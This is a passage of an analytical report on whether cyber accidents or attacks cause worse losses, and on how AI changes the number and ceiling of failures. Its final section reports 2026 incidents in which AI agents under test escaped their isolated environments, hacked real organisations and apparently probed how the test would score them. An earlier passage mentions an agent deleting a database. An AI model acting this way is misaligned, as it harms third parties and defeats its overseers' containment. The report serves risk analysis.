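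Two other studies of cyber losses are relevant to that second question but don't settle the comparison. In *What Are the Actual Costs of Cyber Risk Events?* (2019), Martin Eling and Jan Wirfs separated everyday losses from extreme ones and named human behaviour as the main source of cyber risk, but they counted both deliberate acts and honest mistakes as human behaviour. In *The Drivers of Cyber Risk* (2020), Iñaki Aldasoro and colleagues studied more than 100,000 incidents and found higher costs when one incident hit several organisations at once. Firms that used cloud services had lower costs, especially in small incidents, but the researchers expected growing dependence on cloud providers to make extreme losses more likely. A shared provider can fail through an accident or an attack, so this finding is mainly a warning about N, the number of victims.

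### Lost service sorted by cause

Telephone and internet companies in the European Union must report serious disruptions, and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, publishes the totals. The totals include user-hours lost (users affected multiplied by hours without service), which corresponds to N × T in the loss formula. The figures below come from *Telecom Security Incidents 2024* (Naydenov, Carvalho and Taurins, 2025).

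| Cause | Incidents, 2023 | Million user-hours, 2023 | Incidents, 2024 | Million user-hours, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System failures | 96 | 3,439 | 113 | 548 |
| Human errors | 32 | 181 | 35 | 402 |
| Natural phenomena | 12 | 72 | 25 | 605 |
| Malicious actions | 16 | 214 | 15 | 184 |

Excluding natural phenomena, accidents caused the loss of about 4,570 million user-hours over the two years, and attacks about 400 million. Most of the difference is because accidents were more frequent, with 276 accidents and 31 attacks. The average accident lost 17 million user-hours, compared with 13 million for the average attack.

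Even that small gap in averages is unreliable. The average accident cost about twice as much as the average attack in 2023 and about half as much in 2024. We should expect swings like this when losses are heavy-tailed, because one or two events can determine a whole year's average.

Most of these attacks involved physical damage or theft rather than hacking. In 2024, arson accounted for 93 million of the user-hours lost to malicious actions, cut cables for 61 million and cable theft for 30 million, which add up to the full total. Faulty software changes caused the loss of 515 million user-hours, nearly three times as many as all the attacks.

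Accidents also caused most of the user-hours lost in earlier years. They accounted for about 91% of the 841 million lost in 2020, according to ENISA's *Telecom Security Incidents 2020* (2021). In 2021 the total rose to 5,106 million, and ENISA attributed 90% of it to human error. The Facebook outage of October 2021, which took down WhatsApp, may explain much of the increase, because the reports had begun to cover messaging apps. If 300 million Europeans lost WhatsApp for six hours, that would be 1,800 million user-hours. This is a guess, because ENISA does not identify the companies.

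The pattern reverses for "trust services", companies that issue electronic signatures and the certificates that prove a website's identity. In 2024, attacks caused only 6 of the 44 incidents but 571 million of the 618 million user-hours lost (Naydenov, Carvalho and Taurins, 2025, *Annual Report Trust Services Security Incidents 2024*). The average attack caused a loss of about 95 million user-hours, compared with 1.5 million for the average system failure. In 2023, attacks caused almost 99% of the user-hours lost.

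This is probably because a signature company can restart a crashed server, but if someone may have stolen the credentials behind its signatures, it has to cancel them even though its machines still work. Naydenov and colleagues describe a provider that disconnected every system after a ransomware attack that had not reached its trust services. The figures still need caution, because six incidents are very few and half of them involved tampering with personal data, which is awkward to measure in user-hours.

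### NotPetya and CrowdStrike

The best-known destructive cyberattack, NotPetya, cost roughly as much as the CrowdStrike accident. On 27 June 2017, hackers from Russian military intelligence released it through the update system of M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many Ukrainian companies used to file their taxes. It spread between machines using stolen passwords and a flaw in Windows, then scrambled their disks. It demanded a ransom, but victims who paid could not get their data back.

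The NotPetya attack wiped nearly all the servers that kept track of who could log in to the shipping company Maersk's network. One in Ghana survived because a power cut had disconnected it before the attack. Maersk had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers, which took ten days. It put its loss at $250 to $300 million. The American government estimated the total damage from NotPetya at about $10 billion.

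CrowdStrike's worldwide losses may have been about the same as NotPetya's or larger. The accident reached far more machines (a larger N), but the attack did more harm to each (a larger T and D). Maersk lost between 5,000 and 6,000 dollars per machine to NotPetya. Dividing Parametrix's partial estimate of CrowdStrike's losses, 5.4 billion dollars, by all 8.5 million crashed machines gives about 640 dollars each, and even a worldwide loss of 20 billion would give about 2,400. Maersk was one of NotPetya's worst-hit victims, so the true gap in average loss per machine was probably smaller.

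The two events also had more in common than the words "accident" and "attack" suggest. Both began with an update that customers' computers trusted. The attackers behind NotPetya aimed at Ukraine, but the malware spread to dozens of countries, including Russia, where it hit the oil company Rosneft. Some of the damage abroad may therefore have been accidental in the strict sense, because nobody wanted it.

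Attacks make up 23 of the 24 events on Johansmeyer's list of costly cyber events, which seems to be clearer evidence that they have heavier tails. But the list leaves out disasters that people do not usually call cyber events, such as the accidental North American blackout of 2003, which was costly enough to qualify.

### Searching for the worst failure

The main argument that attacks are more dangerous is that an attacker can compare many possible failures and choose the worst, while an accident triggers one more or less at random.

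Suppose a country's systems contain 10,000 possible failures, whose severity follows a power law with a = 1.3. A random failure causes less than 1.7 times the smallest possible loss half of the time. The worst of n failures typically causes a loss of about

m × n^(1/a)

With n = 10,000 and a = 1.3, the largest loss is typically about 1,200 times the smallest. An attacker who could inspect only 100 of the failures would still typically find one 35 times as bad as the smallest.

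An attacker gains most from searching for the worst failures when the tail is heavy. If a were 3, the worst of 10,000 failures would be only about 22 times as bad as the smallest, so the attacker would gain much less by choosing carefully.

This advantage would be hard to see in the tail exponents. The chance that the worst of n failures exceeds some very large loss x is approximately n(x/m)^(−a), which is n times the chance for a single random failure but has the same exponent. Accidents and attacks could therefore have identical exponents even if a typical attack were hundreds of times as destructive.

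In this calculation, the attacker chooses from the same 10,000 failures that can happen by accident, so the worst possible loss is the same for both. A long enough series of accidents would eventually include it. An attacker who searches for the worst failure makes it happen sooner, which matters a great deal if accidents would take centuries to produce it.

An attacker can exceed the worst single accident by combining failures. Two unrelated faults that each occur on one random day a year will fall on the same day about once in 365 years. An attacker who controls both can trigger them together on the first attempt, and can also disable safeguards first.

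The security researchers Ross Anderson and Roger Needham described this difference in *Programming Satan's Computer* (1995), a paper about cryptographic protocols, the exchanges of messages that computers use to prove their identity to one another. Ordinary engineers have to cope with things going wrong by chance, but a protocol designer has to assume that an opponent controls the network and will give subtly wrong answers at the worst possible moment. Millions of random tests may never produce the sequence of messages that the opponent would choose.

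Attackers can also choose when to strike. Suppose a blackout does ten times the usual harm during the worst 1% of hours, perhaps on the coldest nights. A randomly timed blackout then does 1.09 times the usual harm on average. An attacker who picks one of the worst hours does ten times the usual harm, or about nine times the average for a randomly timed blackout.

Attackers can also prolong the damage, even when it stems from an accident. The hackers who cut off power in Ukraine in 2015 flooded a utility's call centre with calls so customers could not report that their electricity was out. Ransomware gangs often destroy a company's backups before they encrypt anything else. The Carnegie Endowment contrasts Facebook's six-hour outage with Log4j, a widely used piece of software in which researchers disclosed a serious accidental flaw in November 2021. The first fix took two weeks, and hackers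 were already exploiting the flaw by then. Experts expected the full clean-up to take years because so many other products contained Log4j.

Accidents can also help attackers find weaknesses. Brett Goldstein, a Vanderbilt University professor who once ran a Pentagon technology unit, argued this in the Washington Post after the outages of November 2026. The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Vet Who Predicted Outage Chaos Issues Darker Warning* quotes him saying that each failure "showed how a small piece can bring down a large system". He expects adversaries to deliberately try what a contractor did by mistake.

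Goldstein thinks weaknesses used to be fairly safe from attackers because there were too many systems and too few people who understood them. AI can now read enormous amounts of technical information and pick out the weak points. In the calculation, AI raises the number of failures an attacker can inspect. If that number rose from 100 to 10,000, the worst failure found would be about 35 times as bad.

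He also wants defenders to use the same tools to rank single points of failure and fix the worst first. That would remove the worst potential failures, whether accidents or attacks would have caused them. It is hard to say whether attackers or defenders would gain more from the tools, because an attacker needs only one weakness that still works, but defenders have their own network diagrams and can test their systems openly. Goldstein's warning that some future system will not recover is a prediction, and he acknowledges that every system did recover this time.

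The search argument assumes that attackers want to cause as much harm as possible and can tell which failure would do so. Many attackers meet neither condition. Criminals want to be paid, spies want to stay hidden, and almost nobody outside a power company knows how its grid would respond to a particular fault. An AI agent could also try many actions to find one that completes its task, without any person wanting harm. That would make the contrast between random accidents and deliberate searching less sharp.

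### Advantages that accidents have

Those who cause accidents often already have access that an attacker would have to steal. CrowdStrike, for example, could already send files to the operating system kernel on millions of computers. Hackers can get this kind of access, as they did with M.E.Doc, but doing so takes work and may fail.

Attackers may also choose not to use their access fully. In 2020 Russian spies hid malicious code in an update from SolarWinds, an American maker of network software. About 18,000 customers installed the update, but the spies broke into only a small fraction of them because they wanted information, not an outage. A careless programmer with the same access could have crashed all 18,000 networks within hours.

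Deterrence can prevent some attacks, but it can't stop a mistake that nobody has noticed. A government that could black out a rival's cities may hold back because it fears retaliation or wants to save the weapon for a war. A company that doesn't know its update is faulty has no reason to hold it back, and will send it even to its own customers and allies. Punishing careless companies may make them more careful, but they can still miss faults.

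Accidents are more frequent than attacks only in some sectors. European telecommunications companies reported about nine times as many accidents as attacks in 2023 and 2024. Edwards and colleagues found nearly twice as many negligent breaches as malicious ones, but Advisen's database has 53,317 malicious incidents and only 17,845 negligent ones. After correcting for the long delay before many incidents enter the database, Eling and colleagues found that malicious incidents had grown exponentially over two decades.

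Where accidents are more frequent, the difference can easily outweigh a small difference in exponents. Suppose accidents happen ten times as often as attacks, with a = 1.4 for accidents and 1.3 for attacks, and both have the same smallest loss. Attacks become the more common cause of losses only above the size at which

10 × (x/m)^(−1.4) = (x/m)^(−1.3)

The solution is x = 10^10 × m, so if the smallest loss, m, is 1 million dollars, the crossover comes at 10,000 trillion dollars, roughly a hundred times annual world output. A gap of 0.1 between two exponents therefore makes no practical difference, even if it is real. A gap of 0.5 would matter, because the crossover would come at only 100 times the smallest loss.

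### How far a fitted tail can go

A power law assigns some probability to losses of any size, including impossible ones. Under the power law fitted by Clauset and colleagues, about 1 in 4,500 large American blackouts would affect more than 150 million customers, close to all the customers in the country. The American mainland has separate grids, so such a blackout is much less likely than the formula implies.

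Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Nicholas Taleb proposed a way to handle this in their 2016 study of deaths in wars, which cannot exceed the world's population. If L is the smallest loss and H the largest possible one, they convert each loss Y into

φ(Y) = L − H × ln((H − Y)/(H − L))

The conversion hardly changes small losses. A loss of 1% of H stays at about 1%, but a loss of 90% becomes 2.3 times H, and the converted value goes to infinity as Y approaches H. Cirillo and Taleb fit an unbounded distribution to the converted values, then convert the results back, which gives a finite average even when the fitted exponent is below 1.

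Even with a bound on the size of a war, the average that Cirillo and Taleb calculated was considerably higher than the average of the wars on record, because the record contains too few of the largest wars. The method is also difficult to apply to engineering accidents because nobody knows H, the maximum possible loss. With a = 0.64, the Advisen estimate for negligent losses, raising H from $100 billion to $10 trillion makes the average loss about five times as large. We therefore have to estimate H separately, from what systems control and how people repair them.

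The true tail can also be heavier than the fitted one. Didier Sornette, a physicist who studies extreme events, calls events "dragon-kings" if they are too large to belong to the same power law as the rest. One of his examples is Paris, which is far larger than you would expect from the sizes of other French cities. He argues that dragon-kings have their own causes, such as feedback that makes many parts of a system act together. This contradicts the usual interpretation of a power law, in which large events are small ones that happened to grow.

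Nuclear power may be an example. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Spencer Wheatley, Benjamin Sovacool and Sornette, 2017) reports a tail exponent of 0.5 to 0.6 for the costs of nuclear accidents after Three Mile Island, a heavier tail than most of the estimates for cyberattacks. Chernobyl and Fukushima together cost nearly five times as much as the other 173 events combined. Neither was a software failure, and a tsunami set off the accident at Fukushima, but they show that accidents can have extremely heavy tails when a machine contains something that can poison a region.

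Blackouts show no clear sign of dragon-kings. *Self-Organized Criticality in Solar and Stellar Flares* tested whether the ten most extreme events in each dataset fitted the same curve as the others, and the most extreme blackouts did. The test is weak because the dataset has only about 210 blackouts and ends in 2002. The blackout of August 2003 cut off perhaps 17 million American customers, more than twice the previous record. An event of that size should happen roughly once in 90 years with a = 1.3, or about once in 24 years with a = 1.0, which is within the standard error. The 2003 blackout therefore does not require a special explanation.

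Data breaches are a harsher test of whether a fitted curve holds beyond its data. The largest breach in Edwards and colleagues' data was the theft of 130 million card numbers in 2009. Just over a year after their data ended, Yahoo disclosed a 2013 theft that turned out to involve about 3 billion accounts. Their fitted curve for malicious breaches predicts one that large about once in a thousand years. Yahoo's accounts may not be comparable with the sensitive records they counted, but the example shows that a curve can fit ten years of data well and still fail badly just outside them.

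### Where each is worse

Attacks have tended to do more harm than accidents where people cannot safely resume work until they are sure the intruder has gone, as with electronic signatures and probably health care. Most of the American hospital services that failed during the accidental CrowdStrike outage were back within six hours. In June 2024 criminals attacked Synnovis, which analyses blood samples for hospitals in London, and the disruption lasted for months. Hospitals postponed more than 10,000 appointments, and one later said that a long wait for a blood test result had contributed to a patient's death.

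In telecommunications, engineers can usually restore service once they find the broken cable or bad update, even if someone caused the fault on purpose. Accidents do more damage than attacks there because they are so common and because a single update can reach a company's whole network.

Accidents have caused the largest blackouts on record, but physical attacks have done much more lasting harm to power grids. In July 2012 India's grid failed across a region with about 620 million people, some 2,700 times as many as hackers cut off in Ukraine in 2015. Hackers have rarely tried to cause a large blackout, though, so their small successes are weak evidence of what they could do. Since 2022 Russian missiles and drones have destroyed power stations and large transformers across Ukraine, and millions of people have had repeated power cuts over several winters. No software accident has done comparable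 damage to a national grid.

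## Does AI raise the ceiling, or only the number of failures?

AI probably increases the number of software failures, which makes the worst one likely to be larger even if the ceiling, the largest failure possible, doesn't change. AI would raise the ceiling only if it made systems that used to fail separately fail together, slowed their repair, or controlled equipment that software can ruin. There is good evidence that different AI models make the same mistakes. The evidence on repair is mixed, because AI may leave fewer people who can fix a system by hand but help those who remain.

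### More failures under the same ceiling

If losses follow a power law with tail exponent a, the worst of n failures is typically proportional to n^(1/a). With a = 1.3, ten times as many failures make the largest one about six times larger (10^(1/1.3) ≈ 5.9), even though no type of failure has become worse. The same increase in failures makes the largest one about three times larger if a is 2, and about 37 times larger if a is 0.64, the estimate for negligent losses in the Advisen database.

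Anderson estimates that the Microsoft outage cost 7 billion dollars. A failure about six times as large would cost about 41 billion, still well short of a national catastrophe. To expect a service failure costing 100 billion dollars over a similar period, we would need about 32 times as many failures if a is 1.3, but only five or six times as many if a is 0.64.

A physical limit can stop this growth. If H is the largest possible loss, more failures bring the worst loss closer to H but not past it. AI raises H only if it increases the largest possible N (victims), T (hours to recovery) or D (permanent damage) in the loss formula.

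### Models that make the same mistakes

Many companies now build on the same few AI models, which could increase N. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI agents, puts the combined market share of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google at 80%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a fault in one popular model could spread to applications in health care, finance and education. A single company can do little about this. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) points out that a British financial firm cannot see on its own how many others depend on the same model.

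If a provider's service goes down, its customers notice and can try to switch to a rival, but the rivals would need spare capacity. If the three companies have equal shares, losing one would raise the load on all the remaining providers by about 36%. A shared mistake is harder to notice, because the model keeps working and gives everyone the same wrong answer.

The obvious remedy is to use several different models. Engineers tried something similar long before AI wrote code. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and accepts the majority answer. If the versions fail independently, the majority will hardly ever be wrong.

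*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a small missile-defence program from one specification, without discussing it with each other. The researchers ran a million random tests on each version. Six versions never failed, and the rest each passed more than 99% of the tests. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests, far more than expected if failures were independent, and on a few tests eight failed at once.

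*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI in place of the students. Five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages were used to produce 69 programs, 48 of which passed the entry test. If these programs had failed independently, their failures would have coincided on about 115 of the million tests, but they coincided on 429.

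Most of the shared failures came from one geometry mistake. The specification required programs to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. The two circles differ whenever the points form an obtuse triangle. The mistake appeared in programs written by different companies' models and in different languages.

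Voting still helped. Across every possible group of three programs, Ron and colleagues found that average failures fell from 387 per million tests to 131, while the worst case fell from 10,469 to 419. The improvement in the average is less impressive than it looks, because one very bad program accounted for more than half of all the failures and almost any two others could outvote it. The remaining 419 failures in the worst case seem to come from the geometry mistake, which a majority vote cannot remove if two of the three programs make it.

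AI programs are not obviously more alike than programs written by people, since the students' versions failed together on more tests than the AI versions did. But one model can write the same mistake into thousands of companies' software, whereas each of the 27 students wrote only one program.

Larger studies also find shared errors:

- Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, gave 224 programming problems to twelve models. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When the programs all came from one model, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible gain.
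- Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance.
- *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and erred independently, their majority would be right more than 99% of the time.

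Better models may not solve the problem. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agreed more often in their errors, even when the models came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend with a different measure. More accurate models make fewer mistakes, so the number of shared mistakes could still fall. But people would be more likely to trust a mistake that several good models agreed on.

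These experiments measure wrong answers to set questions, so they are only indirect evidence about many companies failing at once. Identical flaws in a thousand companies' code would do harm on the same day only if something triggered them all together. The findings matter most when one model checks another's work, such as the voltage limits for solar plants. The reviewing model will catch fewer mistakes than its own error rate suggests, because the two models tend to be wrong about the same things.

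The earlier calculation about five sectors failing together depended almost entirely on β, the share of the risk that comes from a common cause. Correlated model errors are a reason to expect β to rise as more sectors adopt AI, but nobody has measured by how much.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that backups, monitoring and the ability to undo an agent's actions reduce the risk from each agent's own mistakes, but not the risk from a fault in the model they all share. The paper acknowledges that its figures are illustrative. The argument is right about backups that use the same model. It seems too strong about undoing the damage, since a provider that discovers a bad new version can return all its customers to the old one within hours. This does not help if the old version has the same fault or if the agents have already done something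 irreversible.

### Fixes that arrive faster than companies can test them

AI has also become very good at finding security flaws, which pressures companies to install fixes quickly. The most dramatic example so far involved PHP, a programming language that runs on web servers. Wiz, a security company owned by Google, estimates that about 70% of websites use it.

In August 2026 another security firm, Calif, used an OpenAI model to check PHP's code and found two flaws that could let an outsider take over a server without a password. The flaws had been in the code for more than a decade. Wiz later found the same flaws with help from AI models, according to The Korea Times' *Websites go dark worldwide as AI exposes critical security flaws* (2026).

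The volunteers who maintain PHP kept the flaws secret while they prepared a fix, which they released on 21 October. But the first known attempt to exploit the flaws came on 17 October, according to a timeline in Mondaq (2026) by a consultant who sells crisis planning. Details leaked shortly before the release. ITPro's *‘I've not seen anything like this in a long, long time’* (2026) reports that the network company Cloudflare counted thousands of attempted attacks in the hours before the public announcement and millions within hours after it.

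Security agencies told organisations to install the fix at once or take their systems offline. The Dutch cyber security centre, the French Interior Ministry and Finland's state IT provider shut down websites as a precaution, as did the Port of Rotterdam and many Dutch hospitals, according to TechRadar's *PHP security crisis live* (2026). Many of the sites were soon back online. Other servers may remain exposed for years, because the maintainers fixed only recent versions of PHP. In a survey of 2.6 million servers cited by Mondaq, about 1.5 million ran a version with no fix.

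The original flaws were accidents, but attackers exploited them, and the shutdowns were a deliberate defence. The episode shows how the threat of attack can remove a safeguard against accidents, the practice of releasing fixes in stages. If attackers may arrive within minutes, a staged release leaves most of a company's machines exposed, so the company has good reason to update everything immediately. If every company does this with the same fix, a mistake in it reaches them all at once. The PHP fix seems to have been sound for most users, but a bad one could have caused an outage across a large part of the web.

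The number of fixes has also grown. Microsoft released nearly 1,000 in one batch in September, and by then had issued more in 2026 than in the previous two years combined, according to The Stack's *The smallest Patch Tuesday of the rest of your life* (2026). In November it fixed more than 1,200 flaws, nearly 20 times as many as in November 2025, according to a count by the security firm Qualys reported by Reuters (Vicens and Anand, 2026).

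Suppose each fix has a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking something important at a particular company. The chance of at least one such breakage in a month is 0.6% with 60 fixes and about 11% with 1,200. Microsoft bundles most of its fixes into a few packages, which saves customers the work of installing them one at a time. But a customer who discovers one bad fix may have to do without all the good ones in the same package.

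Testing time may also be shrinking. Yuval Itzchakov, who runs technology at a security start-up, told Reuters that companies install emergency fixes within hours, "often without the full testing cycle". If so, each fix would be more likely to fail, while the number of fixes also increases. Itzchakov's company sells automated hacking tests and benefits from alarm about security flaws, but his description matches what agencies told people to do about PHP.

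Companies do not have to rush every fix. Of about 100,000 flaws that researchers had made public in 2026, attackers were known to have exploited only 1,363, or 1.4%, according to Josh Bressers of the security firm VulnCheck. A company that could identify those few in advance could test fixes for the rest at its usual pace. But AI makes it easier to turn a published fix into a working attack, so a flaw that looks harmless may become dangerous within a day.

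### What officials confirmed about November 2026

On Monday 16 November 2026, three days after the FAA's ground stop and four after the Microsoft outage began, customers of JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank by assets, had trouble using their accounts and making payments. Customers of other banks saw delays only in transactions that involved Chase, according to Business Standard's *What we know about the online banking disruption affecting US customers*. Transactions were posting normally by the evening.

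The next day the US National Security Agency (NSA) lost the internal network its staff use to share classified information. The Indian Express' *US security communications network goes down, 'code orange' issued* reports that the agency staggered its employees' arrival times and later told all but essential staff to stay away. Apple also had an outage that day, which it blamed on an internal update.

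Many people concluded that AI was behind the whole run of failures. The evidence is uneven.

The NSA outage is the clearest case. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said publicly that some systems had not restarted properly after staff installed fixes for PHP. The agency mentioned only a "temporary degradation" during routine maintenance, according to CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability*. Clayton dated the PHP update to about ten days earlier, but the fix had come out almost four weeks before, so he may have misremembered or meant a later one. If he is right about the cause, AI found a flaw, people hurried to fix it, and the fix disabled a network that had not been attacked.

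JPMorgan blamed its outage on a software bug and ruled out a cyberattack. Outlook India's *JPMorgan Chase Outage* reports that an unnamed FBI official told Fox Business the trouble began with software the bank had released that morning. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in an interview that the bank's security patching had caused the glitch (CBS News, *Transcript*, 2026). JPMorgan has not confirmed that the release was a security fix, and no one has publicly linked it to a flaw that AI found.

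Clayton told a House committee that there was no indication so far that the outages were linked. Secretary of State Marco Rubio agreed but added that security fixes sometimes cause short disruptions. Experts told Reuters that the rush to install fixes was probably a major factor, but they inferred this from timing and volume. Bank executives and NSA representatives reportedly gave members of Congress a similar explanation in closed briefings. The Washington Sun attributed that report to three unnamed sources, and The Insider's *Конгресс США уведомили, что массовые сбои компьютерных систем вызваны попытками устранить уязвимости* relays it in Russian.

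The Microsoft and FAA failures don't fit the theory well. The Microsoft defect dated from a July update and had no effect until traffic shifted, and the FAA's trouble started with a router installation. *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* (Mathis, 2026) quotes a New York magazine writer who called the cluster a "lumpy coincidence". Journalists were also looking for outages by the second day, and in an ordinary week they would have paid less attention to an afternoon of slow service at one bank.

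Clayton and the experts could both be right. Pressure to install fixes can cause more failures in many organisations without making them fail at the same time. That would raise the number of failures but not the ceiling. The ceiling rises only when organisations install the same bad fix at about the same time, which did not happen in November.

Bessent compared the disruption to a vaccine, which may leave a sore arm but protects against something worse. The comparison is partly fair because a bank that had never installed the fixes would have been easier to attack. But regulators approve a vaccine only after trials, and Itzchakov complains that companies skip some of the equivalent testing.

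### Fewer people who can do it by hand

The argument that software failures stay small depends partly on there being people who can repair a system or manage without it. If AI does most of the work, those people get less practice, and T could grow. Lisanne Bainbridge made this point about automation in 1983. The newer question is whether it also applies to programmers and other experts whose work AI has recently begun to do.

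In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors in Poland who had begun using AI to spot growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 22.4% of patients, down from 28.4% before they began using it. The study compared two periods rather than assigning doctors at random, so a change in the patients may explain some of the difference.

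In a randomised experiment, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin of Anthropic asked 52 programmers, most of them junior, to learn an unfamiliar coding tool, half of them with an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, those who had used the assistant averaged 50%, and the others averaged 67%. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill most important for repairing it. Anthropic sells coding assistants, so it had no obvious reason to want this result.

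Both studies are small, and neither measured how long anyone takes to repair a broken system. Evidence from actual outages is weaker. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes a series of outages on Amazon's shopping site in March 2026. Amazon had made its own coding agent mandatory for most engineers and cut many corporate jobs. Internal documents linked the outages to changes made with AI, but the company publicly disputed that its AI tools were at fault. Even if the documents are right, we cannot tell whether the outages came from bad code, the loss of experienced staff, or too little time to review the changes.

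Nicole Perlroth, a cybersecurity writer, claimed in a post during the November outages, reproduced by NDTV, that "increasingly few people can repair" the software everyone depends on. She gave no figures on the number of skilled people, but said she had heard that firms that help companies recover from break-ins were booked up for six months. Such a backlog could matter a great deal in a large failure. If the number of specialists halves and the number of emergencies doubles, each specialist has four times as much work, and some victims wait a long time even though every repair is easy.

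Manual skills also seem to survive where companies maintain them. On 22 November, a fault hit the system that calculates the weight and balance of Delta's aircraft in Atlanta. The airline used manual workarounds, and flights left late but safely (Phillips, 2026, *Bessent Downplays Bank Outage Fears*). Airlines have strong reasons to practise such procedures, because regulators require them and a mistake can kill people. An online shop has much less reason to pay for staff who could run it without AI, and society loses less if the shop can't operate that way.

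The risk that AI raises the ceiling comes from grids, water companies and hospitals. In a long blackout, grid operators might lose any AI tools along with their communications, so they would need people who can switch substations by hand and who understand old protection settings. The evidence from doctors and programmers does not show that grid operators have begun to lose these skills because of AI.

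### Agents with broad permissions

An AI agent can do damage quickly if it has permission to change many things. The agent that deleted DataTalks.Club's database needed only one command. If an agent makes one wrong change every ten seconds and someone stops it after half an hour, it will have made 180. A person would make far fewer in that time and might notice the problem after the second or third.

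Speed worries financial regulators in particular. In a speech on 16 November, Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, described AI agents that move their owners' money as soon as they detect a better interest rate or a sign of trouble at a bank. A bank run could then unfold in minutes, before the bank or its regulators could respond. If many of these agents use the same model, they might also all misread a rumour in the same way.

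People can already move money fast. In March 2023 customers withdrew 42 billion dollars from Silicon Valley Bank in one day, about a quarter of its deposits, and the bank failed. AI agents would shorten a run from hours to minutes, but no run can take more than the bank's deposits. Agents could increase the number of banks involved, since busy customers tend to watch one or two banks while agents could watch all of them. Regulators could respond with automatic pauses, as stock exchanges do, but they would have to distinguish a false alarm from a real insolvency, which is hard to do in minutes.

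A fast mistake would be more worrying in a shared payment system. Fedwire, which the Federal Reserve runs for large payments between banks, carried more than $283 trillion in the first quarter of 2026, or about $4.6 trillion per working day. Private alternatives could not handle all of it, according to *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries* (Mueller, 2026). Banks raised this with the Treasury because they feared that advanced AI could help attackers, but a bad update could also stop the system.

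If Fedwire stopped, most of the 4.6 trillion dollars it moves each day would still be paid later. The loss would depend on how many firms missed wages, debts or margin calls in the meantime. It could be small after an hour and very large after a week, so c, the hourly cost, would rise steeply. Fedwire is one of the few systems outside the power grid where a software fault with no physical damage might reach the second tier. AI agents have no known authority over Fedwire itself.

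### What AI does for repair

AI also helps people find and fix faults before they cause harm. The PHP flaws are the best example, because programmers had missed them for more than a decade in software that most websites use. Security researchers found them before any attacker is known to have done so, and OpenAI and its partners had about two months to prepare a fix. Finding the flaws removed a possible cause of a very large failure, though that benefit is harder to see than the weeks of disruption that followed.

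Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser and now a partner at a venture capital firm, thinks AI helps defenders more than attackers. She told Reuters that AI lets companies find ten times as many flaws, though installing fixes on that scale will sometimes cause problems (*Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say*, The Business Times, 2026). Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, has said that the Fed works closely with banks on using AI to find and fix flaws (*Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate*, FedScoop), but neither she nor Neuberger gave evidence about outages.

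The surge in fixes may be temporary. Old software contains a finite number of flaws, so if AI tools work through most of them in the next year or two, the number of urgent fixes should fall. But companies are also writing new code faster, which adds new flaws, and nobody knows yet which effect will be larger.

Faster diagnosis does less for the longest outages than we might hope. If a share s of the recovery time goes on finding the cause, and AI makes that part k times faster, the new recovery time is

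T′ = T(1 − s + s/k)

Microsoft's engineers took about three hours to understand why their servers were overloaded, in an outage that lasted nearly 24. That makes s about 0.13, so even an instant diagnosis would have left an outage of more than 20 hours. AI might also have helped them write the repair, but they would still have had to restart the overloaded servers in stages. In a blackout, s would often be even smaller, because restarting the grid step by step takes most of the time.

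AI therefore seems likely to shorten outages that were already fairly short, those that can be repaired just by finding and correcting code. It would do much less for the failures that could become catastrophes, where recovery depends on fuel, spare parts or people on site. AI could help more with these if it were used to look for the worst weak points before an accident, as Goldstein proposes. Correcting them would lower the ceiling on damage, and the work would not depend on AI being available during a blackout.

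### Agents that break in to finish a task

In July 2026, AI agents caused serious security breaches that no person had intended. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills in what was supposed to be an isolated environment. Between 11 and 13 July, some of the agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out.

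METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published an independent investigation in August. It found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their activity seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test would score them, and METR found less evidence of attempts to steal the answers.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during tests dating back to April. People had misconfigured the tests, so the models could reach real computers. One of the models published malicious software that ran on 15 systems, according to the Anadolu Agency. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September.

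These incidents were accidents in the sense that nobody at either company wanted to harm a real organisation. The people who set up the tests did want the models to hack something, but the hacking reached the wrong computers. The incidents are therefore less surprising than if an agent had broken into a company while booking a hotel.

The agents searched much as attackers do. An agent that is blocked can try another route, and hundreds of agents can share what they learn. They can therefore find combinations of weaknesses that would almost never coincide by chance.

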